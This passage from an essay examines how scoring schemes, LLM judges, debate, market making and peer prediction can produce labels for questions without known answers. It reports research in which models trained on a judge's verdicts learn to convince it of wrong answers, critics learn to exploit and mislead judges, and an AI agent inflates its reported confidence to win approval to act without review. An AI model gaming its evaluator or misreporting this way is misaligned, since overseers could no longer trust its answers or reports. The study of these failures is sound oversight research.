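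A question that every model answers also scores zero, but it still takes up one of the K places. Someone whose bet is favored by the current tally could fill the remaining places with easy questions. They would earn nothing for these questions, but they might protect the bet by keeping out questions that could change the tally.

Both the score and the tally depend on the answer key, which comes from the person who submits the question. A wrong key that only B's answer matches would get the highest possible score and count as support for B. Somebody has to check the keys, and other reporters are a poor choice because they may have bets of their own.

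Hossain and colleagues therefore use a language model to screen the evidence. The model can read all the earlier evidence, and it rejects items that are irrelevant, wrong or repetitive and gives its reasons. For a limited time, anyone can bid in an auction for the right to dispute its decision. Whoever is willing to stake the most money wins and writes a counter-argument. The model then reads the whole exchange and decides again. If it reverses its decision, the challenger gets the stake back and a small reward, and otherwise loses the stake. Trading can continue in the meantime. The market charges each trader the highest price that the pending evidence could justify and later refunds the difference.

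Someone who already knows that the model made a mistake can expect to gain from a dispute, but it is harder to get people to look for mistakes. Suppose it costs $20 to check a question, one accepted question in ten is wrong, and the model upholds 80% of valid challenges. With a $50 stake and a $30 reward, someone who has found a wrong question expects to gain 0.8 × $30 - 0.2 × $50 = $14. Someone who has not yet checked has only a one in ten chance of finding one, so they expect to gain $1.40 for $20 worth of work. The reward would have to be $262.50 for checking to break even, and more if wrong questions were rarer.

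Blockchain systems that rely on public challenges have the same problem. *One Node, Two Roles* (2026) calls it the verifier's dilemma and notes that letting anyone check does not give anyone a reason to. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, show that limiting a dispute to one winner makes the problem worse. If challengers bid for a single place, competition drives the winner's profit towards zero, leaving nothing to cover the cost of checking. If the system instead picks one of N challengers at random, the reward must cover all N challengers' checking costs. Dividing the reward among everyone who proves the fraud can work if the cheat's deposit is large enough to cover all their costs.

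These results do not apply exactly to an evidence market, because bidders there offer a stake that they expect to get back, not a fee. But Lee and colleagues also warn that a cheat's accomplice can take the only available place, which could also happen here. A forger could win the auction through a second account, argue the case badly and lose the stake. If the market allows only one dispute per item, nobody else could then challenge the fake. Hossain and colleagues want an upper limit on stakes so that rich traders can't dominate disputes, but that would also limit how much the forger loses.

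In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) examine how large the stakes should be in prediction markets where people vote on disputed outcomes. They require the voters who could force a wrong outcome to have at least as much at stake as they could gain from it, and they also pay voters to check the evidence. In simulations based on past disputes, a reward of about $120 or less was enough for 99% of the markets that met their conditions, under their middle assumption about costs. That is a small amount for a market worth millions, but an evidence market might require checks on hundreds of items.

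Liu and colleagues also describe a case in which people disputed a false claim and still lost. In March 2025, Polymarket had a market with about $7 million in trades on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Someone proposed "yes" although there was no agreement. Others challenged the proposal, so holders of a token called UMA voted on it, and they accepted it. The *Wall Street Journal* found, according to The Defiant, that in roughly a fifth of disputes somebody who voted also stood to win or lose money on the result. Liu and colleagues would let anyone who puts up a bond appeal to a trusted reviewer, who could take the stakes of those who voted wrongly. A reviewer could judge such appeals for test questions, which have answers to look up, but not for the question of which model is better.

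Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* proposes that a language model should give the first answer, and that overturning it should take far more than half the votes. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, the best threshold is 95%. An attacker would need 95% of the votes to overturn a correct answer, though 5% would be enough to protect a wrong one. Gensyn has a commercial interest in such designs because it runs Delphi, an AI-settled market platform (The Block, *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*, 2026).

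The high threshold is safe only if the model's answer does not depend on who has bet what. Gensyn suggests fixing the model and its instructions before the market opens. That could work for a question about the weather, because the model can look up the answer in sources chosen in advance. But in an evidence market, the model reads questions, answer keys and counter-arguments from people who may have bets, so their bets can influence what it reads. Gensyn also warns that language models make predictable mistakes, such as siding with whoever sounds more confident. A forger could learn these mistakes and write items that exploit them.

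### Paying for a change of mind

For questions that an outside event will settle, Hossain and colleagues instead measure the quality of new evidence by having a language model, acting as judge, give probabilities before and after reading it. The quality is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, Σ p_after ln(p_after/p_before), which the market adds to its running total.

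In the version of the training programme with places allocated by lottery, if the payroll records (worth +0.8 in log odds) move the judge from 0.5 to 0.69, their quality is 0.074. A judge who already has the records should not move when someone submits them again, and should ignore irrelevant or false items. A good argument for this measure is that, when a judge reasons correctly, the average quality of the evidence equals the amount of information it gives about the answer.

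But it can reward reporters for withholding evidence. Reporter 2 has the payroll records and the figures from the neighbouring city, which are worth -0.2. Submitting both at once would move the judge only to 0.65, for a quality of 0.043. Leaving out the unfavourable figures would raise the quality by 72%. The exact guarantee for outside events assumes that additional evidence never lowers the measured quality, but here the figures do lower it. Submitting the items one at a time would solve this for Reporter 2, because the figures would then add about 0.005. But the payment would depend on how reporters divide up and order their evidence, which the design is supposed to prevent.

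Someone with two accounts could also exploit the running total by posting a misleading claim from one and refuting it from the other. If the claim moves the judge's estimate from 0.5 to 0.8, it adds 0.193 to the total, and a refutation that moves the estimate back adds 0.223. The estimate ends where it started, but the total has risen by 0.416 and the person collects both payments.

So the measure rewards persuasion, because it rewards any change in the judge's belief, whether towards the truth or away from it. It rewards information only to the extent that nothing else changes the judge's belief. Experiments are needed to find out whether bad arguments persuade real judges.

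The deliberation mechanism also pays reporters for moving a reader's belief, but it scores the movement against the outcome. If a false claim moved the supervisor's belief from 0.5 to 0.8 and the programme turned out to have failed, the claim's author would lose 0.916β. The evidence payment has no such penalty. When an outside event decides the label, a misleading claim can waste the city's money and distort the market's probability, but it can't change the label. If the city had no outcome and used the judge's final belief as the label, the same claim would raise its author's payment for evidence and pull the label towards the author's bet.

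## What happens when the judge has read the reporter's argument?

Suppose the city appoints an official to read the case for the training programme and decide whether it worked. The official's verdict becomes the label, and the reporter wrote much of what the official read. AI developers use the same arrangement to train language models on questions without known answers. A second model reads each answer, and its verdict determines the reward.

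### Paying for the verdict

The simplest version is consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer and replies to the judge's questions. Suppose the city pays the adviser $1 for each percentage point of probability that the official finally gives to the adviser's answer. Reporter 1 argues that the programme worked, using the payroll records (worth 0.8 in log odds) and the employer interviews (0.4). An official who starts at 0.5 and weighs both correctly ends at 0.77, so Reporter 1 earns $77. If Reporter 1 persuades the official that the interviews are worth 1.0, the official ends at 0.86 and Reporter 1 earns $86. Only the official's scepticism limits this exaggeration, whereas it would lose money on average under a proper scoring rule applied to a real outcome.

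Researchers often assign the adviser an answer at random, so that it is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses the answer, but the payment favours whichever one is easier to argue for, which may not be the one the adviser believes.

In debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers, and each gains what the other loses. If Reporter 2 shows the official that the interviews are worth only 0.4, the official's probability returns to 0.77 and $9 moves from Reporter 1 to Reporter 2. Reporter 2 can win another $4 by producing the figures from the neighbouring city, which lower the probability to 0.73. A lone adviser would have kept quiet about both. But Reporter 2 could earn a further $18 with a false objection, by convincing the official that the payroll records are worthless and so lowering the probability to 0.55. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate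 as a way to supervise AI, relying on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) uses separate models to forecast and to argue. A predictor forecasts what the judge will believe at the end of the procedure. An arguer then gives whatever argument will move that forecast furthest. The predictor updates, and the two repeat these steps until the forecast settles. The predictor is trained to match the judge's final belief, and the arguer is rewarded for how far each argument moves the forecast.

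Suppose the judge would end at 0.73 after hearing everything. With 0.73 as the label, a prediction of 0.5 has a log score of -0.693 and a prediction of 0.73 has a log score of -0.582. With training, the predictor learns to predict 0.73 immediately, and the arguer has nothing left to add. The developers then discard the arguer and keep the predictor, which can forecast what the judge would believe after all the arguments, even if nobody makes them.

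The predictor doesn't write any of the arguments, so it has no incentive to exaggerate as long as its predictions don't affect the judge. Hubinger recognises that they could, and wants developers to check that the predictor isn't choosing self-fulfilling predictions.

The arguer earns money for moving the prediction in either direction, just as an evidence market pays people for changing a judge's mind. If it presents the payroll records and the neighbouring city's figures together, the prediction moves from 0.5 to 0.65 and the arguer earns 0.15. If it presents the records first, the prediction rises to 0.69, then falls to 0.65 when it adds the city's figures, and the arguer earns 0.23 in total. Hubinger proposes training the arguer to maximize only its earnings from the current step, so that it has no incentive to save information for later.

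The final belief can still be wrong. If a false argument convinces the judge more than any reply does, an excellent predictor will forecast the judge's mistaken belief. Hubinger accepts this and hopes that the arguer can expose earlier lies by questioning saved copies of itself. Srinivasan and colleagues consider market making the closest proposal in spirit to their deliberation mechanism. Their mechanism normally avoids this problem by scoring everyone against an outcome.

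A reader of Hubinger's proposal pointed out another limitation, which is that market making can require much longer arguments than debate. Suppose a judge who can add only two numbers at a time wants the sum of 1,024 numbers. Two debaters who disagree about the total can narrow their disagreement to half the list, then a quarter, and so on, so the judge has to follow only about ten steps. In market making, the judge has no reason to trust a claim about half the list, so the arguer has to go through about a thousand additions.

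### How people judge

Early debate experiments used questions about a text the judge could not see. Michael and colleagues (2023) tested human judges this way, and Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debates between language models. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in these and related experiments were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a 2024 comparison described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), stronger consultants made judges agree with them more often and judge less accurately.

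Debate had an advantage when the judge couldn't read the text, because each debater could quote what the other had left out. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that this advantage weakens when the judge can read the text too.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test with 507 people and no hidden text. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. About half the judges started with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Each judge chose between two specific claims, read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In a debate, two copies of the model defended opposite claims, with three turns each of at most 100 words. In a consultancy,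 one copy defended an assigned claim.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Under consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The result favours debate, but the percentages correspond to only about 90 judges in one group and 80 in the other, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started below 50%. The nine-point difference between the final figures could easily be due to chance.

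A city could also use the judges' confidence. In a pooled sample of people who had read a debate, 61% chose correctly overall, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. These confident judges made up about 28% of the sample. The city could accept their verdicts and send the rest for further study.

Several judges did better than one when their votes were combined. When Carro and colleagues gave more weight to the votes of confident judges, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it.

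### When the judge is a language model

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models as judges, and the results were much less consistent. Without any planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

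They also told some judges to start from a true or false general belief. For Claude Sonnet 4, this barely changed the averages because opposite effects offset each other.

| Judge's planted belief | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Accuracy before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| True | 92% to 75% | 91% to 93% |
| False | 11% to 21% | 13% to 8% |

The consultant, who defended each claim equally often, talked some judges out of right answers and others out of wrong ones. After a debate, most judges kept their original beliefs and held them slightly more strongly. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, starting from false beliefs, improved from 4% to 20% after a debate.

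Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions that predict when a critic helps. In their experiments, a strong model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right, with or without also hearing from a critic. The critic could agree or disagree, so no model had to defend an answer it thought was false.

They tested five pairs of models and measured performance with a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and had no measurable effect in the other two. In the three pairs where the score improved, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting noticeably more right ones.

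In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less itself once it had a critic's opinion to repeat. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems and described the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

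Rebuttals made no measurable difference in these experiments, so a city might get most of the benefit from one answer and one independent critique. The advisers may not need to be opponents, either. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), verdicts were more accurate in 10 of 12 comparisons when two advisers worked through their disagreement together than when they debated. However, those advisers were not paid for agreeing, and advisers who were would have a reason to agree on any answer, even a wrong one.

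### Training on the judge's verdict

Most of these experiments measured how judges responded to models that had not been trained against them. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, did train debaters to win while defending assigned answers to reading questions, and the judge became more accurate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied whether debate improves the answers themselves.

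In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model writes many answers, a judge model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Kenton and colleagues used competition-style mathematics problems. They knew the correct answers but kept them out of training. The solver was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during the experiment.

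The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the judge read a short critique by another copy of the solver before voting. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The solver and critic shared the same trainable model.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
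|---|---|
| Judge who reads only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of what the solver lost by training on a judge's verdicts instead of the correct answers. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell while its reward kept rising, because it was getting better at convincing the judge of wrong answers. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained closely related to the truth and accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the extra two percentage points, because a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't see when accuracy peaks.

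The critic also needed a word limit. In early runs without one, it won almost every debate by exploiting a weakness in the judge. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will lead models to mislead the judge unless developers add such restrictions. They contrast their results with those of Wells and others, whose critic learned to mislead the judge even as the solver's answers improved.

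The rewards affected the models' behavior more than the instructions did. One version of the critic's instructions told it to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions. It still learned to attack them, because it got no reward when the judge accepted a solution. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, it soon learned in training to ignore that instruction, because right answers were easier to defend.

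A further experiment rewarded the critic only when the judge reached the correct verdict. A separate test confirmed that the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones, but the critic learned only slowly to convince the judge. Similarly, an honest and well-informed reporter in the city may still fail to persuade an official who is stubborn or erratic.

Skill at persuasion also seems to transfer easily from one question to the next. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, mathematical ability on new problems suffered more than the ability to convince the judge did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question, whereas different problems require different mathematics. A reporter who deals with the same official every week could learn that official's weaknesses without learning much about training programmes.

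### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) also have a weak model read a stronger model's answer, but the weak model's task is to predict what another model wrote, not to give a verdict.

Each round has three roles. The source is the participant whose answer the method is scoring, the target is another participant who answered the same question, and the expert is a model that makes predictions. The expert first gives a probability for the target's answer without seeing the source's, and then gives another after reading it. The source earns

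ln(probability after) - ln(probability before).

Suppose Reporter 1 is the source and Reporter 2, the target, concludes that the programme worked. If Reporter 1's text raises the expert's probability of that conclusion from 0.5 to 0.8, Reporter 1 earns ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. If it lowers the probability to 0.3, Reporter 1 loses 0.51. Participants take turns as source and target, and the method averages their scores across rounds. The experts also earn log scores for their own predictions, which gives them a reason to state their true probabilities.

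The formula closely resembles the one Lu and colleagues used for written reviews. Qiu and colleagues apply it to the whole text of a model's response. Most of that text is reasoning, so the score depends much more on the reasoning than on the final answer.

Slides about the work use a puzzle to explain the idea. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn? The correct answer is 4, though the obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the radii. Someone who understands why can often guess that other people will say 3, while people who say 3 don't expect anyone to say 4. The answer "4" alone would be a poor guide to what a room full of people who say 3 will answer, but an explanation that mentions the tempting mistake could help an expert predict both answers.

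### What the theorems promise

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior about how everyone's answers are related. Honest answers and honest predictions are then a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payment. When everyone is honest, the source's average score is the mutual information between the two answers, which no one can raise without learning something new.

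Participants who all agree on an uninformative report therefore earn nothing, unlike in classical peer prediction. But participants who all swapped "worked" and "failed" would still earn as much as honest ones if the experts understood the swap.

The second theorem lets people have different priors, as long as the participants and experts come from the same population and their differences are limited. With probability 1 - δ, no one can expect to gain more than ε by being dishonest if the number of participants and the number of experts are both at least

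16 × (I₀ + L₀)/ε × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ).

Here I₀ limits how strongly one person's answer can point to another's, L₀ limits how much two people can disagree about the probability of an answer, and |A| is the number of possible answers. With I₀ + L₀ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires 720 participants and 720 experts for a question with four possible answers. For free text of up to 1,023 characters, it requires nearly 800,000 of each. The proof refers to a version with ε² in place of ε, which would make these numbers about ten times larger.

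The main experiments used only a few participants and often a single expert, so the theorem does not guarantee their results. It is still a reason to prefer large and varied groups, where a lie tailored to one reader is less likely to benefit the reporter.

### A small model scoring larger ones

To test the method against deception, Qiu and colleagues ran several copies of one model, telling some to answer honestly and others to argue for false answers. They checked how well the scores separated the two groups. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that roughly indicate a model's size. The experts had 135 million to 7 billion. For comparison, the experts also acted as ordinary judges, rating each answer from 1 to 10.

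The judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap between the participants and the expert grew, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger. Qiu and colleagues explain that an expert who can't solve a question alone relies more on the source's answer, so an honest answer improves the expert's prediction more and a false one harms it more.

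The pattern was less regular in tests with one honest and one deceptive copy. With 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models as both copies, the honest answer scored higher on 80% of questions when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, 44% when it had 3 billion and 74% when it had 7 billion. A city would have to test several experts on questions with known answers before trusting one, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

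Telling honest answers from deliberate lies is also easier than telling right answers from honest mistakes. Another test measured how closely the scores followed correctness for participant models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | Correlation with correctness, peer prediction | Correlation with correctness, judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | -0.02 |
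| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | -0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | -0.16 | 0.24 |

These correlations are all low, partly because each answer is either right or wrong while the scores vary continuously. But the largest judge did better than peer prediction with any expert, and peer prediction with the largest expert tended to give wrong answers higher scores than right ones. So peer prediction does better only when no judge of comparable ability is available.

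The correlation between the scores and accuracy also varied by subject. When Qiu and colleagues averaged the scores within each subject, the correlation between these averages and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and -0.56 in general knowledge. The city's question about employment requires reasoning, but also local facts that a peer may not know.

In the training experiment, they first damaged an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, a 135-million-parameter expert had given one answer a higher peer score than the other. This restored most of the lost accuracy. Training on a judge's ratings worked less well, even with a 7-billion-parameter judge.

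Four copies of the original model wrote the answers in these pairs, and only one was told to deceive. The three honest copies already had the knowledge that the damaged model needed to recover. The experiment therefore shows that peer scores can undo deception, but not that they can teach a model something its peers don't know. Peer training had little effect on models that Qiu and colleagues had not damaged first.

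### Can an answer change the answers it is scored against?

In these experiments, participants answered independently, so a source's text could mislead the expert but could not change what the target had written. Misleading the expert usually makes its prediction worse, which lowers the source's score. This is the main protection peer scoring offers, because a misled judge would have supplied a mistaken label.

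The basic algorithm, as printed, has one exception because it also pairs each participant with themselves, so each answer is sometimes its own label. In these rounds, an answer scores well if it is hard to predict in advance and easy to copy, which favours long or eccentric text. With four participants, self-paired rounds make up a quarter of each participant's total. The second version of the algorithm and the proofs leave them out, and the city should too.

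Answers could also affect future labels. If high-scoring answers train the models that later act as targets, a false answer that scores well in one round will become more common among the targets in the next. The training experiment avoided this by producing and scoring all the answers before training began. Developers who trained continuously would not have that protection. The slides leave open the question of how to design scores when a prediction influences the answer it predicts.

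Participants can also influence one another's scores by lying in the same way. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers earned more than honest ones once at least half the participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still earned more when two participants were deceptive, but the results were mixed with three. The theorems don't cover such groups, because they are only about what one participant can gain by changing strategy alone.

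Models may produce this result without colluding. If they learned the same mistake from the same training data, each model's answer will help predict the others', and all of them will earn good scores for it. Qiu and colleagues obtained similar results with participants from different model families, so the method does not depend entirely on resemblance between copies. But different families can still share a popular misconception.

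### Persuasion or predictability

Peer scoring doesn't reward evidence that only one person has. The reporter in our example has internal records showing that most of the trainees' new jobs existed only on paper. That reporter would again do better to leave the records out, because they would make the expert worse at predicting colleagues who haven't seen them. A judge, however, could check the records and change the verdict.

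Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the slides. They propose using a group so large and diverse that no member can be sure of being the only one who knows, but they describe this as more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

If the records are forged, peer scoring has the advantage over a judge. It gives the forger nothing unless other participants happen to write the same thing, while a judge who believes the forgery will reward it. A debate gives an opponent a reason to expose the forgery, but the experiments suggest that this works only if the opponent can recognise the error and the judge checks what both debaters say.

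Peer scoring is therefore the safer choice when many reporters have independently studied the same public evidence and the city's best judge is much weaker than they are. A judge is more useful when only one person has the decisive evidence and the city has the resources to verify it. The published experiments do not directly compare the two approaches under training. Qiu and colleagues compare peer scoring with a judge who reads one answer alone, and they list a comparison with debate among questions for future research.

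## What if the reporter also gains from the verdict itself?

The incentive results so far assume that reporters care only about what the scheme pays them. But Reporter 1 might work for the company that runs the training programme, or have bet on the verdict elsewhere.

Take the easiest case for honesty, in which the city allocated places by lottery and will learn whether the programme worked. Reporter 1 believes the probability is 0.6 and receives a log score with multiplier β. Suppose that Reporter 1 also gains b dollars for each unit by which the reported probability rises, so that every percentage point is worth b/100. The expected payoff from a report of q is then

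β × [0.6 ln q + 0.4 ln(1 - q)] + bq.

The score alone peaks at 0.6. Adding b moves the peak to the point where

q - 0.6 = (b/β) × q(1 - q).

When b equals β, this reduces to q² = 0.6, so the best report is 0.775. The table gives other cases for β = $100.

| Outside gain b | Best report | Expected score given up | Outside gain from the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.600 | $0 | $0 |
| $10 | 0.623 | $0.12 | $0.23 |
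| $50 | 0.704 | $2.46 | $5.21 |
| $100 | 0.775 | $7.62 | $17.46 |
| $500 | 0.929 | $43.00 | $164.58 |

The exaggeration depends only on the ratio b/β. When that ratio is small, the report rises by about 0.24 × b/β, so doubling β roughly halves the exaggeration, but no increase in β removes it completely. To keep Reporter 1 within one percentage point of the truth, β must be about 24 times b. If the company would gain $100 for each percentage point, b is $10,000 and the city needs a multiplier β of about $238,000. A market that started at 0.5 could then cost the city $165,000.

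A city that knew b could instead recover the reporter's belief by subtracting (b/β) × q(1 - q) from the report q, which turns 0.704 back into 0.6 when b is half of β. But the same correction would turn an honest reporter's 0.6 into 0.48. It also fails if the company's gain depends on the city's corrected figure, because Reporter 1 will then exaggerate more to compensate.

### When the report decides something

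The outside gain may come from the city's own decision. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an agent that knows how likely its proposed action is to succeed. The agent could be an AI system seeking permission to act without human review. It reports a probability and earns a proper score once the result is known. It also gains if the principal, who makes the decision, approves the action. The principal chooses an approval rule, which sets the chance of approval for each possible report.

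By their impossibility theorem, no reporting strategy can be both truthful and in the agent's interest if two conditions hold. First, for some range of beliefs, the honest report brings less than the largest possible outside gain. Second, around those honest reports, the gain varies nonlinearly with the report. A linear gain like b also shifts the report, but under a quadratic score it shifts everyone's report by the same amount, so one published correction would undo it.

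The principal can't simply punish exaggeration, because an inflated 0.7 looks just like an honest 0.7 from someone more confident. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the number of observed outcomes needed to detect an inflation of size Δ grows in proportion to 1/Δ², so halving the exaggeration quadruples the number needed.

They credit the core of this result to earlier work by Boutilier. They add that the principal creates the problem by wanting to approve every agent above some threshold and none below it. No straight-line rule can do that, so the rule that serves the principal best also makes some agents better off misreporting.

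The solution is to expect exaggeration and require a higher reported probability for approval. Suppose the city must decide whether to expand the programme before the lottery results arrive, and expansion is worthwhile if the programme has at least a 0.4 chance of working. The operator reports a probability and earns a quadratic score, under which misreporting costs $100,000 × (report - belief)² on average. Approval is worth $9,000 to the operator. If the city approved every report of 0.4 or more, an operator who believed 0.2 would report 0.4, losing $4,000 on average from the score to gain $9,000 from approval.

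Now suppose the city sets the bar at 0.7. An operator who believes 0.4 would lose exactly $9,000 by claiming 0.7, so anyone with a lower belief does better to report honestly and accept rejection. Operators with beliefs between 0.4 and 0.7 claim 0.7, and those above 0.7 report honestly. The city therefore approves exactly the operators it would have approved if it knew their beliefs. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a bar works for every strictly proper score, provided that approval isn't worth too much. They also prove that the city doesn't need to know how common each belief is.

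In this example, "too much" means more than $36,000, which is what an operator who believes 0.4 would expect to lose by claiming certainty. If approval were worth $72,000, the city could approve claims of certainty only half the time, which would reduce the expected gain from approval to $36,000. A log score avoids this limit because a false claim of certainty carries an infinite expected loss, but the bar can become absurdly high. It would be about 0.99999998 if approval were worth ten times the multiplier.

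The escape also requires the city to know what approval is worth to the operator. It protects the decision but not the accuracy of the report, because every operator whose belief is between 0.4 and 0.7 now reports 0.7. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that this does harm when other people use the report, for example by averaging it with other forecasts. Using the report as a label would also do harm. If the operator's 0.7 became the label for a colleague who honestly believed 0.5, the colleague would lose money despite being right.

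### Checkers who hold bets

Outside gains matter just as much for the people who check evidence. Hossain and colleagues considered having other reporters check the evidence in their evidence market, with peer-prediction payments to keep them honest, but rejected the idea because a checker may also be a trader. When the tally settles the market, a checker who already has a bet will approve only the evidence that helps it. A checker who plans to trade later will approve nothing, whether the tally or an outside event settles the market, because accepted evidence lowers the multiplier β on their future payments.

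The loss from a lower multiplier is often small. If β falls from $100 to $90, the expected payment for moving the probability from 0.5 to 0.6 falls by only 20 cents. But a future trader has a stronger motive to reject an item, because checking it means reading it. Someone who read the payroll records and rejected them could then move the probability from 0.5 to 0.69 alone and expect to earn $7.40.

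Freeman and colleagues calculated the cost of keeping arbiters honest when they own shares in the market they judge. Each share pays, in dollars, the fraction of arbiters who vote "yes". Suppose one of 20 arbiters owns 10,000 shares. A false "yes" from that arbiter raises the value of each share by five cents, for a gain of $500. To counter this, the market pays each arbiter up to k for matching a randomly chosen colleague. An honest report earns kδ/2 more than a false one on average, where δ measures how much an arbiter's own observation changes their estimate of what a colleague saw. When δ is 1, k must be at least $1,000 to offset the $500 gain, so paying all 20 arbiters could cost up to $20,000.

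Hiring more arbiters doesn't change the total. With 100 of them, each gains only $100 from a false vote and k falls to $200, but the market has five times as many people to pay.

The total does depend on how clear the question is. For the winner of a basketball series, δ is close to 1, because anyone who saw the result expects everyone else to have seen it too. Freeman and colleagues contrast this with the question of whether a candidate lied in a debate. Whether a training programme raised employment is more like the debate question, and at δ = 0.3 the total for the same shareholder would be about $67,000.

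They also had to correct an imbalance in an existing payment rule, which uses the market's closing price as the prior. Suppose that price is 0.89, and that an arbiter who saw a "yes" expects 90% of colleagues to say "yes", while one who saw a "no" expects only 10% to. The first arbiter then earns only 0.01k more by being honest than by lying, which a small bet could outweigh, while the second earns 0.79k more. Replacing the price with 0.5, the midpoint between 0.9 and 0.1, gives both an advantage of 0.4k.

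A trading fee can raise the money if no arbiter does much of the trading. By the formula, the fee must be about 4.6% when δ is 1 and each arbiter's spending is at most 0.1% of the total. If δ is 0.3 and the spending limit is 1%, the fee rises to 29%. These figures assume that an arbiter trades repeatedly and always buys at the lowest possible price. If everyone trades only once, a fee under 5% can be enough on a clear question even when an arbiter does 2% of the trading.

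Hossain and colleagues cite this work as a reason to expect that honest checking would be too expensive, and use a language model with staked disputes instead. The formula supports that expectation for small markets on vague questions, but it gives a price that many traders might accept for a large market on a clear question. Each arbiter's honesty still depends on the others being honest.

### Pushing the price when nothing pushes back

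Someone with an outside stake in the verdict can also try to manipulate it directly. If a market settles at its own closing price, a manipulator who wants a high verdict can keep buying until the price is high. In an election market, other traders would gladly sell at that price because they would eventually profit when the votes were counted, but they have no such incentive in a market with no outcome.

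The self-resolving market that Srinivasan and colleagues proposed in 2023 improves on this by closing at a random moment and using the final reporter's probability as the label. If 20 of 100 reporters are manipulators, there is roughly a 20% chance that the label comes from a manipulator. Suppose the honest figure is 0.6 and a manipulator has pushed it to 0.9. A reporter who moves it back to 0.6 earns 0.311β if the label is 0.6 and loses 0.226β if the label is 0.9. With a 20% chance of the loss, the reporter can expect to gain 0.204β by moving it back.

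But this calculation assumes that the other 80 reporters are honest even when a different report would score better. The expected label is now 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66, so a reporter who cares only about the score will say 0.66. If all 80 do so, the expected label rises to 0.71, and so does the best report. If all 80 then report 0.71, it rises to 0.75. If no new evidence arrives, the best report keeps rising toward 0.9, the manipulators' figure. If there is a one in ten chance that an outcome will settle the market instead, at an average of 0.6, the best report levels off at 0.79, and if the chance is even, it levels off at 0.65.

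Outside gains also distort reports more in such a market because a false report moves the label towards itself. If a reporter's belief and the public figure are both 0.5, and a quarter of any false claim survives in the final label, a small b moves the reporter's best report twice as far as it would with a real outcome.

The theorem for self-resolving markets assumes that nobody has anything to gain outside the market, so it doesn't cover any of this. The design is easier to trust where an outcome has a fair chance of appearing, or where the city can have reporters with no stake report last.

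### How Polymarket settles disputes

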